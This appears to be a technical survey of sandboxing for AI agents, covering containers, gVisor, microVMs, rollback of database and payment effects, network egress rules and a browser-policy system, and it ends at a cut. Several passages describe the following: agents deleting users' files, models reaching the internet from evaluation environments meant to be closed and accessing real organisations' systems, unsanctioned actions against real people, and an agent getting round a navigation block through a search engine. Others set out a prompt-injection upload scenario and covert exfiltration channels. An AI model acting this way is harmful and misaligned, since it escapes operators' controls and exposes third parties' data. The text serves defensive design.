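# Isolation substrates for AI agents: containers, transactional databases and serverless sandboxes

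## What an agent changes and what a sandbox must account for

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop by calling tools and reading their results. The tools let it edit files, run programs, change databases and call outside services. Agents make mistakes and have sometimes deleted files that their users needed, so operators put an isolation substrate between the agent and the systems it works on. This layer, such as a container, a database or a rented cloud sandbox, confines the agent's actions and determines which changes the operator can contain or undo. Substrates differ considerably in what they cover. Restoring a saved copy of a disk can return a project folder to its state of an hour ago, but it doesn't reverse a refund that the agent issued during that hour.

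### The agent loop and the harness

The program that runs the loop is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. The harness runs any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

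A model's context is the text it receives at each call. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, so the harness resends any line a tool prints early in a task with every later call, until it condenses the history to save space.

The harness has a record of which tools the model called, but often not of what the calls did. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, for *Crab*, their system for saving and restoring agent sandboxes. Shell commands made up 60.4% of the tool calls. A command that runs a Python script gives the harness the same information whether the script prints a number, deletes a folder or leaves a server running in the background. A substrate that has to undo an agent's work therefore has to detect what changed, or save everything it manages, rather than rely on the tool names.

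### Where the harness runs

A sandbox is an execution environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine and the network. Developers can either put the agent's whole harness inside the sandbox or keep it outside and have it send commands in. In both cases, the model usually runs on its provider's servers.

*The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) compares running an agent's harness inside the sandbox with running it outside. A harness inside the sandbox has direct access to the files and behaves much as it would on a developer's laptop. But the key that authorises its calls to the model must also be stored in the sandbox, and no part of the agent can have wider privileges than the commands the model writes. With the harness outside, each command has to cross a network, which adds delay, but the conversation history survives if the sandbox fails.

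*Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic's engineers first put the harness, the sandbox and the session log in a single container, so the session was lost when the container failed. They then moved the harness and the log out of the container. The harness now treats a dead container as a failed tool call and can start a new container from a standard recipe. The log survives the crash, but files that existed only in the old container presumably do not.

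Keeping the harness outside the sandbox also means that some tools run outside it. Codex's sandbox applies only to its own shell tool, according to Bolin. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to outside services, must enforce their own limits. An operator can therefore truthfully say that an agent "runs in a sandbox" even if some of its actions happen outside it.

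### Confinement, recoverability and confidentiality

"Sandboxing" often refers to three properties at once: confinement (what the agent can reach), recoverability (what the operator can restore after a mistake) and confidentiality (what information can leak).

Papers on agent isolation don't consistently separate restricting access from rollback, which returns some state to an earlier version. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) defines sandboxing purely as restricted access, and adds that it protects fully only if every relevant effect passes through the restricted channel. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a single boundary that limits what an agent can read and write and also makes rollback feasible. A literature review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), lists two different kinds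 of system under "isolation architectures", one that restricts how an agent's components communicate and one whose contribution is faster rollback.

Suppose an agent has to sort a company's invoices. It runs in a container where it can see only the invoice folder and can connect to one approved site, a public issue tracker. Without escaping the container, the agent can still delete every invoice, with no copy to restore, and paste customers' addresses into the tracker.

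Now let the same agent run on an employee's ordinary desktop, where backup software saves the whole disk before each command. The employee can recover any file, yet the agent can open every document on the machine and send it anywhere. Or take a desktop with no network connection, no backups and a model that runs on the machine itself. Nothing that the agent reads can leave, but it has the run of the disk, and whatever it overwrites stays lost. (Unplugging the network is also a limit on the agent's reach, which is one reason people so easily treat confinement and confidentiality as the same thing.)

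Of the three, recoverability seems the most neglected in research on long-running agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with persistent memory, found any rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works. Sandbox products fall mostly outside the survey, so the figure is weak evidence about them. It also includes three kinds of rollback: reverting a stored fact, reversing a half-finished workflow and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. The last is rarer still, according to the survey.

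### The kinds of state

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a runtime that saves and restores agents' environments, separates local state from remote state. Local state is the files and running processes inside the sandbox. Remote state belongs to a service outside it, and the agent can reach it only through that service's interface. It helps to distinguish six kinds of state when judging what an undo covers.

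The model's context is the easiest state to restore because it is only text, and for that reason Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) treat it as always restorable in *Revisable by Design*. Whether a harness should restore it is less clear. Guo and colleagues leave the context in place after a rollback and append a notice of what has changed, so that the model can use information from the failed attempt without relying on effects that no longer exist.

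File changes include the agent's own edits and the packages, logs and temporary data that programs write along the way. A folder can look local but be stored elsewhere. OpenAI's agent toolkit, documented in *Sandbox Agents*, lets developers attach cloud storage to a sandbox as a directory, but the toolkit's snapshots (saved versions from which work can later continue) skip those directories.

Process memory holds the variables, caches and open connections that exist only while a program runs. To test how much it matters, Wu and colleagues took 50 Terminal-Bench tasks that an agent had completed, interrupted each run once at a random point, and tried to continue from different saved states. When they replayed the recorded actions, 6% of the tasks finished with only the conversation restored, and 48% finished with both the conversation and the files restored. With a live model, which could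 notice missing pieces and try to repair them, the shares were 28% and 34%. Restarting from the beginning always worked, but it multiplied the median time by 1.81 in the replay and 1.55 with the live model. These tasks rely heavily on the shell, and an agent that only edits documents would probably lose less.

A database's contents are its tables and rows, together with the schema, which defines each table's columns. A database that runs inside the sandbox is local state, while a shared database server is remote, and other people write to it while the agent works. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that cleans up records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If the operator restores only the sandbox, the report disappears but the changes to the database remain.

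An agent can also change state in other remote services, such as a payment provider's ledger or a shared calendar. The operator can reverse these changes only with the undo operations the provider offers. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) puts actions that use the network or credentials in a separate tier that requires human approval, because their consequences can extend beyond the sandbox.

The last kind is information already disclosed, whether a customer has read it or an outside company has received it as text. No store under the operator's control holds it, so there is nothing to restore.

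### A task with six actions

A company finds that its billing script has overcharged customers on 200 invoices, and asks an agent to correct the error. The script and the test server are in a sandbox. The invoices are in PostgreSQL, a relational database, on a separate server that staff use while the agent works.

| Step | Action | State involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edits the billing script | Files |
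| 2 | Starts a test server that holds a cache in memory | Process memory |
| 3 | Adds a "corrected on" column to the invoice table and updates 200 rows, overwriting the old amounts | Database contents |
| 4 | Issues a refund to one customer through a payment provider | Remote service state |
| 5 | Emails the customer about the refund | Remote service state, disclosed information |
| 6 | Reads an API key (a password for programs) from a configuration file | Context, disclosed information |

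*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from a small software firm, gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever undoes the change must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Undoing step 1, the edit to the script, requires the file's earlier contents and permissions, and a check for later edits. Waghmare and Sufi simulated a colleague changing another paragraph of a file after the agent's edit, then restored the copy saved before that edit. This erased the colleague's change in all four versions of the test file. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. Where both edits fell on the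 same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. The tests are small and the researchers built the files themselves, but restoring a saved copy would overwrite later edits in any file. If anyone ran the edited script before the undo, the undo must also cover the results of that run.

**Step 2, the test server.** To undo starting the server, the operator stops the process, frees its network port and removes any files it wrote. Returning to the moment just after step 2, with the server running, takes much more, because the operator must restore the server's memory, including the cache, and its open files and connections, all matched to the files on disk at that moment. An operator might need to do this to undo only the database change in step 3.

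**Step 3, the database.** The update destroys the old amounts, so someone has to save all 200 before or during the change. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents working on one system, gives every tool that has an undo a preparation stage that saves what the undo will need, because nothing can reconstruct a deleted database afterwards. The undo then writes back the old amounts, drops the new column and leaves alone any value that staff have changed since. Checking that the database matches its starting state is not enough to show that an undo worked. Waghmare and Sufi dropped a table that the agent had created in SQLite, a small file-based database. This returned the database to its starting state but also deleted a row that someone else had since inserted in that table. Any report that used the corrected invoices would also have to be run again.

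Completely undoing the refund in step 4 would mean returning the money to the company and removing the entry from the provider's ledger and the customer's bank statement before the customer had seen or relied on the refund. The company has no authority over either record. It may be able to charge the customer again, but that is a compensation (a new action meant to cancel the effect of an earlier one), and both entries remain. If the company undoes only part of the task, restoring the invoice table while the refund stands, the table will show that the customer is still owed money, and an agent that repeats the task may issue a second refund.

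Undoing **step 5, the email**, would require removing the message from the customer's mailbox, and from any other device or server with a copy, before anyone read it. Zhai and colleagues accept a follow-up correction as adequate compensation, whereas *CoAgent* lists external mail among the operations that cannot be reversed at all. They disagree mostly about the standard a repair must meet, which is a separate question from how far each kind of external effect can be repaired. A correction may satisfy the customer, but it does not restore the earlier state.

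In step 6, the agent reads a file containing a key. The harness adds what the agent reads to the context and sends it out with the next model call, so if the model runs on a provider's servers, the key has left the company by then. The session log may also hold copies. Zhai and colleagues conclude that an action like this, which changes nothing on disk, never needs rollback. That is right for the file, but a complete undo would have to erase every copy of the key and establish that nobody had used it, and cutting back the context does neither. The company can revoke the key and issue a new one, which makes the disclosed copy useless but is again a compensation.

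### Copy-on-write

Undoing changes to files, memory or databases starts from a copy made beforehand. Making a full copy at every step could add a lot of overhead when an agent takes a hundred steps or more, so systems usually use copy-on-write. Versions share all unchanged data, and the system copies a piece only when it is modified.

Suppose a project folder fills 1,000 blocks of 4 KB each, or 4,000 KB. An operator wants a snapshot before each of 100 commands, and each command changes 3 blocks. Full copies would take 100 × 4,000 KB, plus 4,000 KB for the working version, or 404,000 KB. With copy-on-write, a snapshot is a new list of pointers to the existing blocks. When a command changes 3 blocks, the system writes 3 new ones and keeps the old ones for the snapshot. After 100 commands, the total is 4,000 KB plus 100 × 12 KB, or 5,200 KB, and a little more for the lists. To roll back, the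 system returns to an older list. To create a branch, which is a separate writable version that starts from a shared parent, the system gives it its own list, which diverges from the parent's as blocks change.

Such snapshots are fast. Wu and colleagues measured at most 22 milliseconds per snapshot in ZFS, a copy-on-write filesystem, even after a program had modified 100 MB or created 1,000 small files. How much data is copied when a program later changes a file depends on the size of the shared piece. For a one-byte change, a system that shares 4 KB blocks copies 4 KB, while a system that shares whole files copies the whole file. Copy-on-write also works on pages of process memory and on the storage beneath a database.

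## Process isolation with containers, user-space kernels and small virtual machines

To edit the billing script, the agent runs a program that has to open a file. Programs can't read a disk directly, so they make requests, known as system calls, to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and it controls the hardware and can access all of the machine's memory. On Linux, programs usually open files with the `openat` system call.

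Process isolation limits what a program can reach through system calls, and the designs differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls. In a container, the kernel of the host (the machine on which the sandbox runs) handles them. gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, places a second kernel between the agent and the host and runs it as an ordinary program. A microVM runs the agent in a small virtual machine with its own complete Linux kernel.

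### Containers and the host kernel

A container is a group of ordinary host processes that container software restricts with several kernel features. Namespaces give the processes their own view of the file tree, process list and network interfaces. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory and processor time the processes can use. Capabilities divide the powers of root, the administrator account, into separate permissions, such as changing network settings. Container software usually withholds most of these, so root inside a container can do less than root on the host. Seccomp filters restrict which system calls a process can make and can check simple arguments, such as numbers.

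When the program opens `/work/billing.py`, the processor switches to the host kernel, which runs the seccomp filter and either refuses the call or continues. The kernel then looks up the path in the container's file tree, where `/work` may lead to a folder elsewhere on the host. It checks the file's permissions, which root can override only if the process has the necessary capabilities. If the checks pass, the host's filesystem code opens the file, and the program receives a file descriptor, a number it uses to refer to the open file.

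*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), the original account of Amazon's microVM software, calls seccomp the most important of these barriers. But a stricter seccomp filter breaks more programs. The paper cites earlier research in which a typical Ubuntu 15.04 installation needed 224 different system calls, whereas a trivial Linux program needs 15. An agent that installs packages and picks its own build tools is probably much closer to the Ubuntu figure, so its filter has to leave much of the kernel exposed.

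### Landlock, bubblewrap and Sandlock

A seccomp filter can detect that a program is calling `openat`, but not which file it is opening, because the path is in the program's memory, which the filter can't read. Landlock, another kernel feature, can restrict access by path. A process can use it without root to give up access to everything outside certain folders, and the programs it starts inherit the limits. Newer versions can also restrict network ports and some communication between processes.

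Bubblewrap is a small launcher that runs a single command in new namespaces, also without root. It makes chosen host folders visible in the new file tree. Files outside those folders are absent from the tree, whereas Landlock leaves them in place and the kernel blocks attempts to open them. With both tools, the host kernel handles every system call, as it does for a container.

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, combine Landlock and seccomp in a sandbox for agents on a developer's own machine. They had five goals:

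- It should need no root access, cgroups or container images.
- It should start in under 10 milliseconds.
- The program that embeds it should be able to tighten the rules during a run, for example by cutting off the network once a package installation has finished.
- It should be able to chain commands with different permissions, so that a command that reads private data has no network access.
- It should be able to hold back file changes until someone accepts or discards them.

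Sandlock has the kernel enforce any rule that can be settled in advance. For a rule that only covers whether a folder is readable, the kernel's Landlock module does the check, and `openat`, the system call that opens files, runs at normal speed. If a decision depends on details of the call, the kernel pauses the command while a separate supervisor process handles it. When Sandlock holds back file changes, its default method sends `openat` to the supervisor, which redirects writes to a separate directory.

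Supervisors of this kind are vulnerable to a race condition. After a supervisor reads and approves the network address that a command is about to contact, another thread of the same command might replace the address before the kernel reads it. Sandlock's supervisor avoids this by copying the address, checking the copy and making the connection itself.

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a workstation with an AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command. Redis, an in-memory database, handled 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it. In a Docker container, Redis reached about 76% of the unsandboxed rate. A short network round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20 when Sandlock's supervisor had to check the messages. The extra 35 microseconds would be hard to notice beside a call to a language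 model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

The developers also ran ten checks of the rules, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted folders, connect to a host not on the list or exceed a memory limit. All ten gave the intended result. The checks show that the rules work in ordinary use, but the developers wrote them, and none was an attempt to break out.

Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later. Its memory limit counts the address space a program requests, and Wang and Zheng say cgroups are stronger against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel's memory. Python, Node and common build tools ran once they had access to their temporary folders, but nobody has tested a wide range of software. The design assumes the host kernel is fully trustworthy. For hostile workloads from many customers on one machine, Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM.

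### gVisor's user-space kernel

gVisor's main component, the Sentry, reimplements much of Linux in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel flaws. According to gVisor's *Platform Guide*, the default mode, Systrap, uses seccomp to intercept system calls. When a program makes a system call, the host kernel interrupts the program and hands control to gVisor without carrying out the call. Another mode uses KVM, the virtualization feature built into Linux.

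The Sentry can handle some system calls without help from the host kernel. When a program requests its own process ID, the Sentry looks it up in a table it keeps for the sandbox. The program's processes don't appear in the host's process list.

Opening the billing script takes more work because the file is on the host. gVisor runs a second process, the Gofer, which has access to the container's files. The Sentry used to go through the Gofer to open each file. By default, the Gofer now gives the Sentry file descriptors for the folders the container may use, and the Sentry makes its own `openat` calls relative to them. This avoids a round trip for each operation, but it also requires giving the Sentry more permissions. The seccomp filter around the Sentry could previously block `openat` altogether and now has to allow it with restrictions, such as a ban on following symbolic links (gVisor,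 2023).

The gVisor developers write that no system call passes through to the host. This is true in the sense that the Sentry never forwards the program's own call, but it makes a new one that the host's filesystem code still has to carry out. They argue that an attacker would need one flaw in the Sentry and another in the host kernel to escape, and that the Sentry and the kernel share no code.

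The Sentry lacks some of Linux's features, so programs that depend on them fail. gVisor's developers have been checking software-engineering tasks for such failures, and the possible causes they list include missing system information files, differences in filesystem behaviour and timing bugs that slower system calls make more likely. Agents themselves seem to run well. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three agent harnesses, a Chrome browser and Docker inside gVisor. In one multi-container setup, they had to replace host names with fixed addresses because Docker's name lookup didn't work with gVisor's network code. This was a demonstration by gVisor's own developers, so it provides little evidence of how often an arbitrary project would fail.

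Interception slows each system call. gVisor (2021) published measurements that the Chinese financial technology company Ant made on an Intel Xeon E5-2650 v2 processor. Requesting a process ID took 62 nanoseconds on plain Linux, 236 on Linux with a common protection against processor attacks, 830 in gVisor's KVM mode and 6,249 in ptrace, an older interception mode.

Systrap has since replaced ptrace as the default, so the last figure is out of date. Current figures are hard to find. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, Junior (2026) asked in August of that year why his disk tests didn't match the official ones. Zach Koopmans, a gVisor developer, replied that the official results were about six years old, predated Systrap and needed updating. gVisor's *Production guide* warns of slowdowns for programs that use the disk or network heavily, but predicts little or none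 for those that mostly compute. Installing thousands of small package files would count as heavy disk use.

### MicroVMs and the guest kernel

A virtual machine uses processor features to run a second kernel, the guest kernel, directly on the hardware while confining it to its own memory. A host program called the virtual machine monitor gives the guest virtual devices such as a disk and a network card. Firecracker is a monitor that Amazon built for its Lambda and Fargate cloud services, and it works with KVM.

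Inside a Firecracker microVM, the guest kernel handles `openat`. It finds the billing script in its own filesystem and checks the permissions. If the script's contents are not yet in the guest's memory, the guest kernel requests them from its virtual disk by block number, and Firecracker reads those blocks from storage on the host. The host kernel handles the block reads but never receives the request to open the file.

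Agache and colleagues chose a virtual disk over a shared host folder for security. A shared folder would let the guest reach the host's filesystem code, which is large and complex. A virtual disk is less convenient for an agent's work because someone has to copy the project into the microVM and copy the results out.

Firecracker offers only a few virtual devices and has about 50,000 lines of code. QEMU, a general-purpose monitor, supports more than 40 devices and has over 1.4 million lines. KVM adds 120,000 lines in either case, and Agache and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Linux for scheduling and storage leaves more code to trust. In case an attacker takes over Firecracker, a wrapper confines it with namespaces and a seccomp filter that allows 24 system calls and 30 device-control requests. The filter can be this strict because Firecracker always does the same few things, whereas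 a filter around the agent would have to allow the system calls of any program the agent runs.

Compatibility is good because the guest runs real Linux. Agache and colleagues found that only programs with special hardware needs failed to run. These include programs that need a graphics processor, because AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says Firecracker doesn't support accelerators.

Firecracker requires a Linux host with KVM, so Docker wrote a new virtual machine monitor for its agent sandboxes, which also run on Mac and Windows laptops. On a rented virtual machine, Firecracker runs its virtual machines inside another virtual machine. When Oracle compared this arrangement with a physical server, processor speed differed by about 3%, but random disk access was nearly 1.8 times as fast on the physical server.

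### Start-up time and memory

The published start-up times come from different tests on different machines. According to the Linux news site LWN, Firecracker's specification allows about 12 milliseconds for Firecracker's own process to start, and up to 125 milliseconds more for the guest to start its first process.

| Design | Start-up time | What was timed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | About 6 ms | A complete `echo` command, Ryzen 5 5500U, 2026 | Wang and Zheng |
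| Docker | About 44 times as long | The same command and machine | Wang and Zheng |
| Bubblewrap | About 30 ms | No test described | Wang and Zheng |
| gVisor | About 200 ms | No test described | Wang and Zheng |
| Firecracker | About 12 ms plus 125 ms | Monitor start, then guest boot, Amazon i3.metal | LWN |
| Firecracker, 50 starting at once | 146 ms for all but the slowest 1% | From the start command to the guest's first process, Amazon m5d.metal, 2020 | Agache and colleagues |

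The Firecracker boot times cover only the period until the guest starts its first process, before any agent tool has run. They also apply only to a stripped-down guest kernel. With the standard Ubuntu 18.04 kernel, booting took another 900 milliseconds, partly because the kernel searched for old devices that Firecracker doesn't have. Amazon kept a few microVMs already booted because even 125 milliseconds was too long for a waiting customer, and some services now start from stored snapshots instead.

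Start-up time matters more when the harness creates sandboxes often. If each of 100 commands ran in a new sandbox, Docker would add about 26 seconds to the task and Sandlock about half a second. If the harness instead kept one Docker container open for the whole task, it would add only about a quarter of a second, which is negligible.

Agache and colleagues measured about 3 MB of memory overhead for each Firecracker microVM and 131 MB for QEMU. QEMU's overhead would roughly double the footprint of a 128 MB guest. Firecracker's 3 MB covers only the monitor, and the guest kernel uses part of the memory the operator assigns to the microVM. A container has no second kernel. gVisor has one, but it takes memory from the host and returns it as the workload changes, so the operator doesn't have to set aside a fixed amount.

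### Whether a container is a security boundary

Some engineers say that containers are not a security boundary at all, because every process in a container sends its system calls to the shared kernel that also enforces the container's limits. That kernel is large and has flaws. If hostile code can reach a serious flaw through any permitted call, it may gain control of the kernel, and with it the namespaces, the filters and everything else on the machine. The gVisor developers describe a workload that shares the kernel in this way as "only one system call away from host compromise", and they extend the criticism to Landlock and seccomp.

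Container escapes have happened in practice, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* confirms a since-patched flaw in runc, which many agent sandboxes use to start containers.

The usual view is that a container's security depends on its configuration and on whom the operator is defending against. Before Firecracker, for example, Amazon's Lambda used containers to separate functions belonging to the same customer and virtual machines to separate customers. A container that runs without root, with few capabilities and a narrow system-call filter, exposes much less of the host than one with full privileges.

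That reply is harder to apply to agents. According to an opinion piece published by Docker, sharing a kernel was acceptable while developers knew what was in their containers and feared mainly their own bugs. An agent runs code that nobody has reviewed and that a malicious web page or package may have influenced. Wang and Zheng make the same assumption, yet still rely on the host kernel. The disagreement is over how likely such code is to carry a working attack on the kernel, rather than just delete files or send out a password.

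Coding agents often need to build and run containers themselves, which also makes configuration a problem. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) argues that doing this inside an ordinary container requires privileges that undermine the isolation, so each agent session should have its own microVM. The post compares microVMs with full virtual machines, containers, language-level sandboxes and no sandbox, but leaves out gVisor. Perot and Chen ran Docker inside gVisor by granting it every capability, which gave it root's powers over the Sentry but none over the host. Docker has a product to sell, and the post gives no start-up times to support its claim that microVMs involve no trade-off.

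The *Balkanization* review found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark, so the case for a separate kernel rests mostly on how much host code each design exposes. Agache and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code. In their experience, this is mostly the same code that a virtual machine monitor uses.

That is reason enough to use a separate kernel where strangers share a machine, or where an agent runs code from unknown sources. When an agent works on its owner's project, the folders and passwords inside the sandbox are probably the larger risk. If a microVM has access to a developer's entire home folder, it protects the host kernel, but the agent can still access every document in that folder.

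### The billing task under each design

In step 1 the agent edits the billing script. In a container, under Landlock or in gVisor, the script is often in a host folder that the operator has shared with the sandbox, and in that case the edit changes the only copy. In a Firecracker microVM, the edit changes the virtual disk. None of these boundaries keeps the earlier version. Sandlock can hold the edit for approval through its copy-on-write layer, which the operator has to turn on before the command runs.

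If the agent runs in a container or under Landlock, the test server in step 2 is a process on the host. In gVisor it is an entry in the Sentry's process table, and in a microVM it exists only in the guest's memory. Deleting the sandbox stops the server and frees its port, which is easier than finding leftover processes on a laptop. But it also deletes the cache, which isolation alone does not back up.

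Docker's post promises that if an agent goes wrong, its user can delete the sandbox with "nothing to roll back on your host". This is true only if the agent worked on copies. An edit to a shared folder remains after the sandbox is deleted, and so do the 200 changed invoices, the refund and the email, because they were never inside the sandbox. Isolation could have prevented the last three only by blocking the agent's connections to the database, the payment provider and the mail service, but the agent needs the first two to do its job.

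Isolation helps more with step 6. An operator can keep the agent from reading the key in the configuration file by leaving the file out of the sandbox or denying access to it with Landlock. If the file is inside and readable, the host kernel, the Sentry or the guest kernel will open it like any other file.

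## Network access and credentials

A microVM's guest kernel keeps an agent away from the host's files and processes, but it doesn't prevent the agent from refunding the wrong customer through an external payment provider. The refund is an ordinary network request to a machine the agent is allowed to contact, and the provider carries it out because the request includes a valid key.

An agent's power over an outside service depends on a network route to the service and a credential the service accepts, such as a password, an API key or a logged-in browser session. An agent that has only a route can do whatever the service allows without a credential, which on some sites includes posting text in public. Blocking the route stops the agent from using a credential itself, but anyone who finds the credential in the agent's output can still use it. Operators limit routes with egress rules, which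 govern traffic leaving the sandbox, but must limit credentials separately.

### No network

The strictest egress rule is to give the sandbox no network access. An operator can put a container in a network namespace with no outside connection, or start a microVM without a virtual network card. This blocks package downloads as well as data leaks. An agent could still edit and test the billing script if the sandbox already held the script's dependencies, but it couldn't reach the invoice database.

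A harness outside the sandbox can call the agent's model directly, but a harness inside needs a network route to the model provider. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets rules for organisations that test the hacking abilities of its unreleased models under reduced safeguards. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's API, the API keys stay outside the sandbox, and the tester verifies this configuration before every evaluation.

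Anthropic wrote these rules after discovering that some networks it had believed closed were open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to have no internet access, and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but telling them this did not block it.

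A later assessment by Anthropic (2026) adds a fourth incident, which the first review had missed, and raises the number of runs involved from six to seven. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real systems for part of a simulation. It now says that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. It still believes that isolating the environments from the internet, as intended, would have prevented the incidents.

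The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents in virtual machines internet access so that they could download tools. It had judged the risk of this access acceptable for earlier models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that the agents aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI evaluators must now justify internet access each time.

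According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its models had also taken less serious unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting forms. The company has stopped internet access in all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring work.

### Allowed domains

Most agents need some network access, so a common compromise is to let a sandbox contact only listed domains. The list doesn't control what the agent does on an allowed domain, such as whether it reads a page or deletes it, or whether it uses the company's account or somebody else's.

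Identifying the host takes some care because the kernel handles only the numeric address a program connects to, not the domain name it looked up. Whoever controls a domain can also change its address after a check has approved the name. Sandlock, the sandbox that Wang and Zheng built for developers' machines, looks up each allowed name once, at the start, and then allows the program to connect only to those addresses. It can't accept wildcards such as "every site under example.com" because they don't provide a fixed list of names to look up. Wang and Zheng also warn that an agent allowed to call a legitimate service may be able to reach an attacker's endpoint at the same address.

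An allowlist of domains may not stop an agent from leaking data if an approved site accepts uploads. Suppose the allowlist includes a public code-hosting site because the billing script's libraries are there. An attacker could plant instructions in a web page, along with a key to the attacker's own account on that site, and the agent might follow them and upload the customer list. The allowlist would permit the upload because it goes to an approved domain. Withholding the company's credentials wouldn't help, since the upload needs only the attacker's key.

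Many companies run a **package mirror**, a server that stores copies of public software packages, and let sandboxes install from it instead of the public registry. The agent then can't reach the registry's upload functions. But installing a package can run code that came with it, so hostile code can enter the sandbox through the mirror. If the mirror fetches missing packages on demand, it passes the requested name to the public registry, so an agent could leak a secret by putting it in a made-up package name. A mirror that serves only a reviewed, fixed set of packages avoids this, but someone has to add each new package by hand. For agents that need the internet mainly to download known tools, as in AISI's tests, a fixed mirror may be enough.

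### HTTP methods and paths

A web request includes a method, such as GET to fetch data or POST to submit it, and a path, which identifies a page or operation on the host. A proxy, a program that relays traffic, can check both. It could let an agent fetch libraries from a code-hosting site but refuse every POST, which would stop ordinary uploads to an attacker's account there.

HTTPS encrypts the method and path, so to check them the proxy has to decrypt each request and encrypt it again before sending it on. Programs in the sandbox accept this only if they trust a certificate authority that the operator controls. Some programs carry their own list of trusted authorities and stop working behind such a proxy. Sandlock inspects HTTPS requests only if the operator turns this on, and otherwise can restrict only the destination of HTTPS traffic.

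Rules that filter requests by HTTP method rely on the convention that GET requests only read data. Some servers break this convention and change data in response to a GET. More importantly, a GET also sends text to the host. If the agent requests `/search?q=` followed by a customer's address, the host receives the address and probably logs it. The harm depends on who can read the log. At a large documentation site, that may be only the staff, but if an attacker runs the site, the attacker gets the address immediately.

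The proxy could refuse any request with text after the question mark in its URL, or permit only an exact list of pages, but this would break search and many APIs. A small leak would also remain, because the agent still chooses which pages to request. With 256 permitted pages, each request can convey 8 bits, enough for one character, so someone watching could receive a 20-character key in 20 requests. This is a lot of trouble for most attackers, and ordinary mistakes wouldn't leak data this way, but it is a reason to give an agent no network access when it handles very sensitive data.

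### ceLLMate and browser agents

Some agents click, type and scroll in a browser where the user is already logged in. Rules about clicks make little sense here, because a click at the same point on the screen may open an email or delete it. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment in which an agent that was stopped from navigating directly to a site reached it through a search engine. The paper's system, ceLLMate, checks HTTP requests, because the browser usually has to send one to change anything on a website.

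Enforcing a policy on an agent's web requests first requires matching each request to an action. The website's developers publish these matches in a file called an "agent sitemap". On Amazon, for example, the file would list a POST to a certain checkout address as "PlaceOrder". The developers or another trusted party then write policies that allow an action, deny it, or allow it under a condition, such as a maximum price.

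When the user gives the agent a task, a language model picks the smallest set of policies that the task requires. It works only from the user's request and the policy descriptions, so text on a malicious page can't influence the choice. After the user confirms the selection, a Chrome extension enforces the policies for the whole session and blocks requests to unrelated domains.

Conditions such as a spending limit are harder to enforce than plain permissions. Amazon's order request doesn't contain the total price, so ceLLMate's extension reads it from the checkout page beforehand. If the agent changes a quantity and orders before the page updates, the check could use the old total. The prototype slows the agent down to prevent this. A limit of $50 per order still permits two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count requests and block them after a set number.

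Meng and colleagues tested how well models choose policies for 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each chose exactly the right set in at least 94% of the tasks in every category. On 32 shopping tasks that also required values such as a price limit, they got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time. The models sometimes withheld a permission the task needed and sometimes granted an unnecessary one. Users are supposed to catch these errors when they confirm the policies, but they may well approve such dialogs without reading them closely.

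Meng and colleagues tested enforcement on GitLab, a code-hosting platform, with a policy that let the agent read, comment on and upvote issues. They ran 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent and attempted actions such as deleting a project. ceLLMate blocked all 12. This is good evidence that the extension enforces its rules, but every script needed an action that the policy denied. The policy would not have stopped a hijacked agent from pasting a secret into a permitted comment, and they say that ceLLMate doesn't judge what comments contain.

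ceLLMate's checks add little time. A sequence of 11 page visits took 13.9 seconds without ceLLMate and 14.9 to 16.0 seconds with it, depending on the size of the sitemap. Obtaining sitemaps is a bigger obstacle. The researchers wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab operations, and a browser agent may visit thousands of sites whose owners haven't published one. ceLLMate also doesn't yet check WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates.

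### Credentials outside the sandbox

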